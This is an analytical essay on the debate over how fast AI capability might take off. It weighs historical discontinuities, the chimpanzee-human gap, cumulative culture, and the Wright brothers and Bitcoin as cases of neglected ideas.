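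The nuclear case gives some support to AI Impacts' claim that value for money changes smoothly, though it is a single case, with rough numbers and a government as the buyer. It does not support the claim that a weaker version will transform the world first. The price of explosive power changed little in 1945, but a commenter on Christiano's post observes that it took an entire campaign of conventional raids to do damage comparable to that of a single nuclear mission.

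It is less clear how much power the jump gave its owner. Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive and a two-year lead would not. Several commenters pointed out that the United States had a lead of just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, and never used it to dominate the Soviet Union. Some attribute this to restraint. Others say it had too few bombs, and slow bombers that Soviet jets could have shot down. One commenter concludes that the bomb is a poor analogy for AI, because software, once written, needs no factories. That seems right, but the lack of factories would make a jump in AI more abrupt than the nuclear one.

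### How often this has happened

AI Impacts spent several years looking for other cases. Its researchers collected events that looked like jumps, partly by offering the public a bounty for suggestions, and found historical data on some measure of each. They measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of the earlier trend. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity. They called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

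AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and another 53 caused smaller or less certain ones. At least one large, robust jump occurred in 32% of the trends. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats that share as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

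Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, says that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The average trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but such jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress.

The ten events are the bomb, the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Few of these changed the world quickly. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and failed after about a month.

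Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but aren't the product's main purpose. Counting the less certain cases, 11 of the 16 feature trends had a large jump. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had one. Christiano would expect this, because he predicts smooth progress only in things that people are trying hard to improve, but six trends is a small sample.

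The flight and the missile show how steady progress on one measure can cause a jump on another. Airplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but they couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one had the range to do it. The record then rose about fourfold. Grace thinks somebody watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump from missiles.

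### A rival list, and a lower number for AI

A commenter on the 2021 debate offered a higher estimate, from a sample of 50 technologies that he considered random enough. He judged each from its history and found a big discontinuity, or at least a plausible one, in 12 (24%). These included aviation, printing, radar, aluminum and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. He made these judgments quickly, without measuring trends. He later guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or four in 50 (8%).

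Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered him case by case. Shah accepted the bomb and the printing press, and thought that aluminum and rockets probably counted. Radar, he said, improved quickly because countries at war spent a lot on it, which gradualists would expect. The type of transistor on the list was slower and less reliable than its rivals at first. He still found 24% reasonable as the chance of a big jump somewhere in a technology's history, but gave four reasons for a much lower figure in the case of AI:

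- The question is about a jump at one particular point, around human-level ability, and not at any time in the history of the field.
- People have worked on AI for 60 years and now put great effort into it, so they have probably found most of the easy large gains.
- Nobody can point to anything that should cause a jump, whereas the bomb and spaceflight look as if people could have seen them coming.
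- The jump under discussion was gigantic, as if the first bomb able to destroy a city had also destroyed the Earth.

Together these brought Shah's estimate for the extreme scenario far below 5%, before allowing for the chance that his whole approach was mistaken. He gave a higher probability to milder scenarios, including a takeoff that merely fails Christiano's test for a slow one.

The point about timing is the most convincing of the four. The one about foresight is weaker, and Shah wondered whether it was hindsight. In 1937 nobody knew about fission, and by Ord's account only two physicists, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, had thought of a neutron chain reaction. A list of known causes for a jump in explosive power would therefore have been empty. By April 1939 the *New York Times* was writing about the possibility of large fission explosions.

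### Do base rates apply to "totally new physics"?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, doubted that such counts could settle much. He imagined an alien telling somebody in 1800 that new physics will one day produce bombs able to level cities, and asked how likely the first such bomb would be to destroy the Earth. Bensinger thought that the history of boats and buildings was almost useless here, and that even a little uncertain reasoning about the physics would be worth more. In his view, no law of nature requires new inventions to start out unimportant. He compared relying on base rates to walking into a bookstore and worrying that it won't have your book because most stores don't sell books.

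Shah agreed that "totally new physics" should change the estimate, but not that it makes the base rate worthless. If one technology in 20 has had some dramatic property, he would start at 5% and adjust for what he learned. His example was a stranger called Alice who might have a fake skeleton hidden in her house. You can bet against it at ten to one while knowing nothing about her, but you should change your mind if you hear that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. He said he had not heard comparable evidence about AI.

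The AI researcher Richard Ngo added that history is evidence about people as well as physics. He argued that great leaps of insight are rare, so people will probably take a route to AGI that doesn't need one, if such a route exists. Bensinger replied that this is no evidence about how large the explosion will be. Both points seem right, since how people reach AGI is a separate question from what happens when they do. But if the route consists of many small improvements to systems that already work, there should be earlier systems to learn from, which the builders of the first bomb did not have.

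Shah therefore thought that most of the disagreement was about whether general intelligence is different in kind from what neural networks already do. He saw no reason to think so, and asked why the human brain should differ in kind from a network that recognizes images. Bensinger answered that he was relying on a known example, human beings, and not on mysterious new physics. Humans can do particle physics although their ancestors never needed to.

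## Chimpanzees and humans: a near relative with little of the value

Chimpanzee brains share most of their design with human brains, but chimpanzees have almost no effect on the world compared with humans. Christiano considered this the best argument against his view. If the last systems before AGI resemble chimpanzees, hardly anyone will pay for them, and powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has barely changed.

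The website If Anyone Builds It, which supplements a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, describes the anatomy. Both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra engineering module that would explain why only they have reached the Moon. Humans have some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main difference is that their brains are three or four times larger. Brains in the human line grew a little at a time, yet a huge gap in ability opened up quickly by evolution's standards. (Humans didn't descend from chimpanzees. Living chimpanzees stand in here for an ancestor that the two species share.)

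In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of their environmental impact. He asks where to find a primate that drives with only ten times the human accident rate, or chimpanzees whose spaceships get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Nobody has a scale for brain technology, so the 95% is a figure of speech. Evolutionary time gives a crude measure of cost, though. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, and the human and chimpanzee lines split roughly six or seven million years ago, a little over 1% of that time. If AI development followed the same proportions, a chimpanzee version would cost nearly 99% as much as a human one and be worth very little. By the rule that a weaker version needs a larger share of the value than of the cost, nobody would build it for its own sake.

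### Evolution wasn't trying to make anything useful

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution never selected them for usefulness, so they were not failed attempts at making something useful. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) calls this the "changing selection pressures argument".

A chimpanzee's survival depends little on designing technology, doing science or building up a culture. There is some overlap, or humans would never have evolved. But Christiano thinks it is small enough that evolution could have never made a simple change that would make chimpanzees much better at these things. Evolution can't favor a skill because it will help distant descendants. It also works mostly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, even if their group benefits enormously.

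A change in a species or its surroundings can also make evolution select strongly for a skill that hardly mattered before, and the species then improves at it quickly. Christiano doesn't expect a similar shift in AI research as a whole, because developers want useful systems all along.

He therefore expects smooth progress in whatever people are trying to improve or evolution is selecting for. He thinks sudden jumps are possible in everything else, as with the product features in AI Impacts' historical survey. The ability to build spaceships falls in this second group because evolution was not selecting for it.

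If this is right, the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee will be very different from a chimpanzee, because people will have designed it to be useful. Developers who want general ability early will accept systems that are slow, expensive or weak. Christiano thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world of 2018.

Christiano also argues that the chimpanzee case is limited evidence. If there is a one in four chance that evolution's different aim was enough to cause the leap, then the leap had at least a one in four chance of happening even if intelligence is an ordinary technology. Observing it can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is special by four at most, so someone who started at 10% should end up no higher than 31%. Yudkowsky answers that theories which explain away the few awkward cases often deserve a low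 probability to begin with. If the chance were one in fifty instead, the same person could go from 10% to 85%. These figures are invented, but they show that the limit is tighter the more plausible Christiano's explanation was beforehand.

### A small change with wide effects

Yudkowsky agrees that evolution wasn't aiming at technology. He thinks chimpanzees are useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors needed, so no species would have evolved each of these skills separately. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, but they turned out to be able to do everything that building a nuclear plant requires.

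He takes this as evidence about which designs are possible. Natural selection works by adding genes, but not too many, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must produce them. That addition is no less possible because evolution didn't select for the ability to build nuclear plants.

He concedes that the path will probably look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality. Modern training methods let an AI absorb shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data, so GPT-3 could cover a wide range of subjects while being, in his view, less deeply general than a chimpanzee. Such systems might have a large economic effect. But somebody may find the more general design before the shallow systems have cleared regulation and spread through the whole economy.

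Yudkowsky objects that Christiano never says how much ability evolution got for a given investment, or how the curve would change with human developers in charge. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano finds a reason to set aside the awkward case of chimpanzees and then goes back to assuming smoothness. The objection is fair, because a reason why chimpanzees might mislead us about AI doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth.

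The two positions are partly compatible. Perhaps a small change does produce wide generality, and evolution was slow to find it because selection did not favor generality. A developer who wanted generality could then find the change early, while the rest of the system was still weak. Yudkowsky calls this very plausible, but says it doesn't settle how fast progress would be afterward. The developers would presumably be excited by the result and give the system a hundred times more computing power. The system might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as exact arithmetic and writing code.

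### Ngo's two questions

Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two claims: that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. He gives these claims probabilities of 50% and 30%, and stresses that the numbers are very rough. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%.

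On the first claim, he considers why other animals have so little culture, even though chimpanzees have good general and social skills and parrots can form words. He gives three possible explanations:

- Culture isn't much use to an animal until its other abilities are close to human (40%).
- Culture would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly (45%).
- Culture is too complex for such an animal to acquire (15%).

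Only the second possibility supports Christiano's argument. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and speakers can lie, so a single animal that is slightly better at language may gain nothing. Ngo doubts this explanation because many altruistic behaviors faced the same problem and evolved anyway, often by starting among relatives. He still finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

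Simple mathematics supports the first explanation. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) generations, counting the inventor's. The same formula applies to neutrons in a nuclear pile. At 90% a skill lasts 10 generations, at 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. A slight improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable. Ngo takes this as a sign that AI might also improve abruptly once its other skills are good enough.

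A participant in the discussion of *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out that if the oversight theory is right and evolution merely missed an opportunity, many species should benefit from better cultural skills even without bigger brains. Breeding experiments could test this in principle, but they would take a very long time.

On the second claim, Ngo doubts that people are much better than evolution at finding what they have missed. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. He also suspects that people who had never seen a culture would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from one.

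Developers may also know what they want but be unable to train for it. They might train an AI on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3. The training would then be aimed at the wrong target, much as evolution was. Christiano replies that this happens within single training runs but not across the whole field, where people notice what is missing and try something else. Ngo accepts that this has been true so far but expects the problem to grow.

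He calls Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and says that writing the critique moved him only slightly toward a very fast takeoff. That seems about right, because his 15% is the chance that one particular reply to the chimpanzee analogy works, and the gradualist case has other support.

### Brains or culture

The human brain may not be what set humans apart from chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the main difference is symbolic language and technology that builds on itself. He calls this a "zero-to-one" difference, which cannot be repeated.

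*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023) explains how such a difference could arise without any leap in the brain. The animals of one generation together go through many billions of learning steps, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only slight genetic changes carry over. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, each generation started where the last had stopped. Human power over the world could then rise sharply while brains continued to improve smoothly.

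Specialists call this process cumulative culture. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, compares it to a ratchet because people keep useful changes and build on them. It produces things that no one person could, such as the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics. The process can also reverse, as it did when Tasmanians lost complex tools. Researchers think changes in their population made the tools harder to preserve. If so, their technology declined even though their brains had not become any worse.

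However, brains are still part of the explanation. A chimpanzee can't learn from the books in a library, so something about human brains must let people take culture in. Derex describes an open dispute over how much cumulative culture depends on individuals who can reason about causes. In some experiments people improved a technology without understanding why it worked, but this doesn't rule out a role for understanding. Recent work suggests that human culture is unusual because people never seem to run out of new things to add to it, which may require more demanding abilities, such as reasoning by analogy. Derex also reports that simple tools whose workings are easy to see can improve even when people copy them poorly. The threshold may therefore be less sharp than the formula suggests.

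For AI, the cultural explanation favors Christiano. A language model learns from a vast stock of human writing, so even a weak one starts with much of what chimpanzees lack. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts part of this, saying that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI because AIs had some knowledge of both from the start. But it adds that humans may have crossed their threshold only when many different factors were all good enough. If so, AI could still lack one of them.

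AIs might also take a second step of the same kind if they began to accumulate their own knowledge. A commenter on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) imagines a million copies of one model each gathering a week of experience, which is then used to train the next model. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, replies that the models would also learn their own mistakes, become confident in them, and get worse over time. Another commenter thinks the models might not get worse if they checked their work against experiments and human reviewers. If this worked, AIs would build up knowledge themselves, where today's models mostly get it from people, and the gain could be large.

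### Half a word processor

The chimpanzee argument is about a forerunner that exists but is nearly worthless. AI Impacts considers a related idea, which it calls "starting high". The first example of any new technology raises some measures from zero to a positive number, and that number may already be large. The first airplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build airplanes the width of an atom first. The first AGI may likewise have an enormous effect on the world from the start.

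One reason to expect this is that AGI may not come in poor but working versions, just as half a word processor isn't a useful early version of one. AI Impacts says it doesn't understand the basis for this argument well enough to explain it.

AI Impacts replies that a measure that mattered would nearly always be part of a broader one that people were already improving by other means. Before word processors, people produced documents with typewriters and pens, so the first word processor raised the quality or speed of office work by some finite amount. AI Impacts similarly finds it hard to imagine a trait of an AGI revolutionizing the economy without causing a jump in older measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. It thinks such jumps are rare, though it admits it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

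This reply helps explain "starting high", but it can't rule out a jump. Explosive power per kilogram jumped with the atomic bomb, even though the bomb had to compete with older explosives.

A better answer to the word processor example is that a program can be halved in more than one way. Deleting every second line of the code leaves nothing that runs, but leaving out tables, footnotes and the spelling checker leaves a program that plenty of people would buy. Developers choose which half to build first, and they will choose one that works. Evolution did not select for what customers would buy, which is again Christiano's point.

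AI Impacts adds that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a human, then humans are examples of a lesser version. Humans also show that an intelligence can reach the human level without immediately going far beyond it, although people usually attribute this to the limits of human hardware.

### Useful systems with large gaps

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 were a test of the analogy. Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that existing systems were nowhere near able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. *If Anyone Builds It* says weaknesses in long-term memory and continuous learning may be holding AI back in a way they never held back humans. Yet these systems had many customers, which would be unlikely if anything short of human generality were useless.

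They had many, and AI coding tools were selling on a large scale. In the interview with Byrnes, recorded around February 2026, the host, Liron Shapira, says that he has written software since he was ten and now hardly looks at his own code. He says the AI takes half an hour to do jobs that used to take him a weekend. This is one enthusiast's account, but Byrnes, who has reason to doubt it, believes the reports. He says language models can now do more than he would have guessed if pressed earlier.

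Ngo noted a reason for this in 2020. An animal in the wild has to be good at everything it needs to survive, whereas people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. A chimpanzee that is excellent at one part of an engineer's job has no engineer to do the rest, but a coding tool that forgets yesterday's work is still valuable if its user remembers it.

Training also seems to have followed demand, as Christiano expected. Byrnes mentions that AI companies commission specialized data for subjects that the internet and books don't cover. Developers who notice which skills are missing would do this, so it counts somewhat against Ngo's worry that they would keep aiming at the wrong target.

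Model size is weaker evidence. According to If Anyone Builds It, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is more than a thousandfold increase in four years, equal to five or six successive increases as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models became much more useful, but none of these increases had an effect like the arrival of humans. A later one still might, since nobody knows where a threshold would be. One reason to doubt it, from AI Impacts, is that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using a lot of it by the time they get near AGI.

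So AI below human generality can be useful, and Yudkowsky never quite denied it. He expected companies to make money along the way, but claimed that the next step could be vastly larger anyway. Sales of coding tools can't refute that claim. They also can't settle the argument about 95% and 10%, because nobody knows what fraction of the final technology these tools contain.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the best recent case for a much larger step. He thinks that language models are the wrong kind of AI to reach superintelligence, and that a simpler and far more powerful kind remains undiscovered. He cites the human brain as proof that this kind can exist, because people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He expects the new kind to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, with between zero and 30 person-years of research.

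On his account, the success of today's AI would make weaker versions of the new kind harder to sell. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human writing. A brain-like AI would start from nothing, and for most of its development it would be worse than a language model at anything a customer might want. By the time it was worth buying, it would need little more work to go far beyond humans. AI Impacts considered a similar threshold for machines competing with people, but here the competition is with an older AI.

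A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that Christiano's argument also applies to a new kind of AI. Byrnes expects that training a superintelligence will take about one gaming chip. More than a year before anyone can do that, the commenter argues, somebody should be able to use a large cluster of chips to train a weaker system that automates much of AI research. Byrnes answers that progress will be gradual only if some problem is slow to fix, and he can't see what that problem would be. Gradualists can argue that developers will already have made any one easy improvement, but not that they will have made all of them.

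The commenter's reply works only if someone with a large cluster is interested in the new approach at that stage. In a follow-up conversation in November 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his view requires the research that leads to world-changing AI to be in the mainstream of the field. Christiano said that something like that was a "load-bearing assumption". He expected any such line of research to have more people working on it than language models had in 2021. Byrnes, by contrast, expects the decisive work to come from researchers who play with toy models and publish their results openly.

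## The Wright Flyer and Bitcoin: ideas that few people were looking for

Two brothers who ran a bicycle shop built the first successful airplane, and a programmer using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin. Neither invention came from where most of the money was going. Yudkowsky uses both to argue against Christiano's assumption that the research leading to world-changing AI will be in the mainstream of its field.

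### An airplane for less than $1,000

By 1900, people had been trying to fly for a long time. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. That year Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile.

Langley then tried to build a version that could carry a person. The War Department gave him $50,000 and the Smithsonian added about $20,000, together worth very roughly $2.5 million today. His engine produced 52 horsepower. The machine fell into the Potomac River on October 7, 1903, and again on December 8. Nine days later, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, with a 12-horsepower engine. They said the whole effort had cost them less than $1,000.

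The Wright brothers succeeded largely because they understood wings and control better than anyone else. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. They worked out that a standard number in the lift formula was about 50% too high. Then they built a six-foot wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wings to find which shapes worked. They also saw that a pilot has to balance an airplane actively, much as a cyclist balances a bicycle. They let the pilot twist the wings and move a rudder and an elevator, and they made hundreds of practice glides in 1902 before adding an engine.

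In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky lists the Wright brothers' wind tunnel and their work on stability among his examples of a "secret sauce", a missing ingredient that makes everything else work. He adds that the Wrights built prototypes first, but not ones that flew 80% slower. That is true of powered airplanes carrying a person, but their earlier gliders flew, and the brothers learned much of what they needed to know from them. The gliders were weaker versions in a technical sense, but hardly anyone would have paid for one.

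Hardly anyone would have paid for the 1903 Flyer either. Its longest flight covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, and a gust wrecked it the same day. The brothers needed two more years to build a machine that could fly 24 miles. The US Army bought its first airplane from them in 1909, for $30,000, and the first scheduled airline to use airplanes opened in 1914.

Christiano emphasizes this delay in a September 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He says that the Flyer had to get much better before it was important, that it became more like an industry as it improved, and that this is closely related to why so few people were working on it.

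Whether the Flyer was a jump depends on what you measure. The commenter who counted big discontinuities in 50 technologies included aviation, and credited the Wrights with being more analytical and capable than anyone before them. Shah replied that going from no flight to flight was a jump, and that he expects similar jumps in particular AI skills, but that the Flyer had little effect on anything people cared about. Ajeya Cotra explains Christiano's view similarly in a later conversation with him and Yudkowsky. Christiano's prediction of smooth progress applies to the cost of traveling a mile, which many people were trying to cut, but not to the height at which people flew, which almost nobody was trying to improve.

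### What Bitcoin took from earlier digital cash

Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin in October 2008 and started the network in January 2009. Most of the parts already existed:

- David Chaum's company DigiCash offered digital cash in the 1990s, but relied on a central authority to check that nobody spent the same coin twice. It went bankrupt in 1998.
- Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta had shown how to link time-stamped records in a chain, so that nobody can alter an old record without changing all the later ones.
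- Adam Back's Hashcash made computers solve a costly puzzle before sending an email, to discourage spam.
- Wei Dai's b-money was a proposal for a currency with no central issuer, in which the users themselves keep the accounts.

Nakamoto's paper cites the last three. In Bitcoin, computers compete to solve a puzzle like Hashcash's. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the chain and receives new coins as a reward. Everyone accepts the chain that took the most work to build, so a cheat rewriting an old payment would have to redo the work faster than all the honest computers together. This means no company has to check transactions to stop people from spending a coin twice.

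Yudkowsky asks where to find the earlier paper that had all but one of Nakamoto's ideas and led, a year before Bitcoin, to a currency with a tenth as many transactions. No such paper seems to exist. Dai's proposal had several of the ideas, but nobody turned it into a working currency.

However, an earlier business, e-gold, did much of what Bitcoin's users wanted. Founded in 1996, it let customers pay each other over the internet by transferring ownership of gold in the company's vaults. At its peak in 2006 it handled more than $2 billion of payments a year, far more than Bitcoin did in its first few years. Bitcoin was at first a step backward in the amount of money moved online outside the banks.

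Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from e-gold. American prosecutors charged the company in 2007, and it pleaded guilty the next year to money laundering and operating without a license. He says a 10% better version of e-gold would have achieved nothing, because somebody had to invent a currency that could hold off the regulators long enough to grow. This is a fair example of a threshold, since a design with no company to prosecute could keep growing where e-gold could not. But e-gold was itself a valuable forerunner, so the example is weaker evidence that such forerunners are missing.

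Bitcoin also took a long time to matter. In October 2009 an early exchange offered about 1,300 coins for a dollar, so all the coins in existence were worth around $1,000. In February 2021 they were worth more than $1 trillion. Their total value had grown a billionfold in a little over 11 years, doubling every four or five months on average. Even with such extraordinarily fast growth, anyone who missed Bitcoin in 2009 could still notice it in 2011 or 2013, when it was larger but still small. Rivals had years to copy the code, and many did.

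### A world without secrets

Yudkowsky calls Christiano's picture of AI "perfectly anti-Thielian". Thiel argues that people look for secrets only if they believe there are some left to find. He partly blames the slowdown in physical technology, such as the flying cars that never arrived, on people no longer believing in secrets. In the world Yudkowsky thinks Christiano is describing, there would be no secrets about AI. Many powerful organizations would know the path to AGI and how profitable it was, and would fund each stage as soon as it was worth funding.

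He says such a world can be described, and he has written fiction set in one. People there have factories for mRNA vaccines ready before any pandemic, because somebody has calculated how valuable they would be. On Earth, nobody had built them when Covid-19 arrived. He argues that if investors overlooked that opportunity, we shouldn't count on them to find every profitable line of AI research.

His 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which is about when a person can reasonably expect to know better than established institutions, gives the background to this view. Stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading on it, which also corrects it. Mistakes persist when people can see them but can't profit from them. Someone who thinks houses are overpriced, for example, has no easy way to bet against them. Research seems more like housing than stocks. A scientist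 who thinks everyone else is taking the wrong approach can't bet against it, and has to find the money to try another one.

Yudkowsky also doubts that markets are as farsighted as the argument requires, even where trading is easy. His example was September 2021, when share prices dipped over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, weeks after he had read about them. Christiano pointed out that the market had dropped only 1.5% over a few days, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a move of about 2% was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings, so the vaccine factories are a better example of his point.

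His central claim is that many technologies begin as unprecedented prototypes on the margins of a big field, where too little is invested to guarantee that two groups are trying the same thing. The Wrights spent a tiny part of what the world was spending on better ways to travel. Advances in AI could begin this way too, however much money AI research attracts.

He still accepts that AGI might come from a well-funded route, even from the middle of the gold rush. That would fit a little less well with the history he knows, in which somebody usually had to depart from the popular forecast, but he admits that historians may write more about the interesting cases. He also notes that leaders in crowded industries can have a unique advantage, as TSMC does in chipmaking.

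### Small prizes and few searchers

Christiano doesn't deny that the Wrights knew things that others did not. In a longer exchange with Ngo and colleagues, he says he thinks that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that more people generally work on a problem when the returns are bigger. He considers the first a strong regularity of technology and the second a slightly weaker regularity of society. Each would make it rare to find a world-changing secret with little work.

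Rob Bensinger suggests that nearly everyone may have known where to look for a working airplane but also known that finding it wouldn't make them rich, and that the Wrights may have found it because they cared more about flying than about money. Yudkowsky, summarizing Christiano's view, says it allows for a secret in this case, but only because the industry was tiny and the invention was nearly worthless in itself.

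To see why the number of people looking for an idea matters, suppose that each has a 1% chance per year of finding it, independently of the others, and that whoever finds it keeps it secret.

| Independent searchers | Chance that nobody finds it within a year | Average time between the first and second discoveries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 11 years |
| 100 | 37% | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5 weeks |

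An idea can go unfound for years when only ten people are searching, and whoever finds it can then have a long lead. If a thousand people are searching, someone finds it almost at once and a rival soon follows. This pattern doesn't depend on the 1% figure, which is invented.

But this argument depends on the researchers searching independently. A thousand researchers who are all improving the same method may be no more likely to find a different idea than ten independent searchers would be. Yudkowsky's complaint about the research market is essentially that money brings in more people without making them look in more places. To answer him, Christiano has to argue that the prize is large enough that at least some of them will.

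Langley's failure gives Yudkowsky some support. The War Department was willing to pay for a flying machine, and gave Langley fifty times what the Wrights spent. He spent the money on a powerful engine, but control was the harder problem. Still, $70,000 was a small sum for a government and a museum, and it went mostly to one team, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when hundreds of teams have billions.

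Bitcoin is a harder case for Christiano because hardly anyone was looking for it, though it eventually became enormously valuable. He can answer that people are drawn by the returns they expect, and that few expected much from digital cash after DigiCash failed. That seems right, but it weakens the reassurance his argument offers, because a valuable idea can stay neglected for as long as people underrate it. Although everyone now expects AI as a whole to be valuable, they may not expect every approach to it to be.

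Yudkowsky accepts that most things take a lot of work, but says this alone doesn't distinguish the two views. Sometimes the work takes 20 people, or 200, and he thinks core research teams often don't get much better beyond about 50 people. Christiano's conclusion also needs the financing step, in which several groups first spend less and get much of the benefit.

Yudkowsky also argues from differences in ability between people. He says Steve Jobs couldn't find anyone 90% as good as himself to run Apple, even with almost unlimited money to offer. If there are such gaps at the top among billions of human beings, who are all built alike, he sees no reason to expect leading AI projects to have close rivals. Ngo asked for a source, and Yudkowsky said he was recalling what an acquaintance had just told him. Christiano replied that he was expecting future technologies to progress like past ones,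 which doesn't require him to claim anything about chief executives.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, thinks someone like Jobs is roughly what you should expect if you pick the most extreme of many people on several traits at once. Based on data on market shares, incomes and the timing of innovations, he expects leaders in advanced technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers. That would suggest that some secrets exist, but that a single group isn't usually a decade ahead. Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves during that time.

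In the conversation with Cotra, Christiano describes his disagreement with Yudkowsky as "innovation" versus "industry". He thinks that innovations start small and that progress becomes more predictable as they grow into industries, so big jumps get rarer as a technology becomes more important. Christiano asked for a technology other than nuclear weapons that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky expects from AI, and Yudkowsky said that one could as easily point to the Flyer. The Flyer fits Yudkowsky's account of where inventions come from, but it is a poor example of sudden impact because people had years to prepare for commercial aviation after it flew.

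### Can an efficient market be surprised?

Bensinger's objection applies even if markets are perfectly efficient, because prices can't reflect facts that nobody has discovered. The physics of nuclear bombs meant that building one took rare materials and a vast industrial project. If one person could have built a bomb quietly, the first one might have been made that way, much as Andrew Wiles worked in secret for seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Similarly, there may or may not be some unfamiliar algorithm that reasons about science as well as a human does without much computing power, and Bensinger doesn't see how we could learn which from the efficiency of AI research.

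He would find it reasonable for Christiano to dismiss such an algorithm if Christiano understood intelligence in detail and was confident that he knew how AGI would be reached. But he is puzzled by the idea that efficiency alone could bring the probability down to something like 5%.

This objection is sound but limited. Many researchers will find an idea sooner than a few would, but their number doesn't determine how much the idea is worth.

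Shah replied with a hypothetical. Suppose that in a great many other fields, new facts have very rarely had an immediate large impact. Shah finds it reasonable to assume that the pattern has some cause we haven't identified, and to expect it to continue until we learn otherwise, rather than to say that those fields have nothing to do with AI, since there are plenty of causes we don't know. Bensinger agreed that the form of the argument was valid, but would be surprised if it were strong enough to make a sudden AGI absurd.

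Shulman suggests this may be because technologies usually combine the work of thousands or millions of people, so individual surprises tend to average out, as they do when you toss a coin many times. He says this has been true of computer science too. He expects AI progress to speed up enormously once AI helps improve its own hardware and software, but he thinks a giant leap from a single algorithm at exactly the same time would be a separate and unlikely event. Ngo adds that it also matters how competitive innovation is and how easily people can understand and exploit the world in general.

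These replies make a sudden leap less likely. Averaging works when many contributions are similar in size, but fails when one is far larger than the rest combined. Shah and Shulman reasonably rely on such contributions having been rare in the past, but Bensinger is right that this history can't bring the probability close to zero.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worried about how to apply Bensinger's reasoning consistently. If he gave a jump in AI more than a 5% chance because it depends on unknown physical facts, he would apparently have to do the same for countless startups that promise to revolutionize their industries. Their plans also sound plausible from the inside and depend on facts about the physical world, yet most of them fail. He mentions Thiel, who has made a great deal of money as an investor and has backed many startups with grand plans for physical technology.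 Karnofsky doesn't think any of those startups has come close to achieving its vision.

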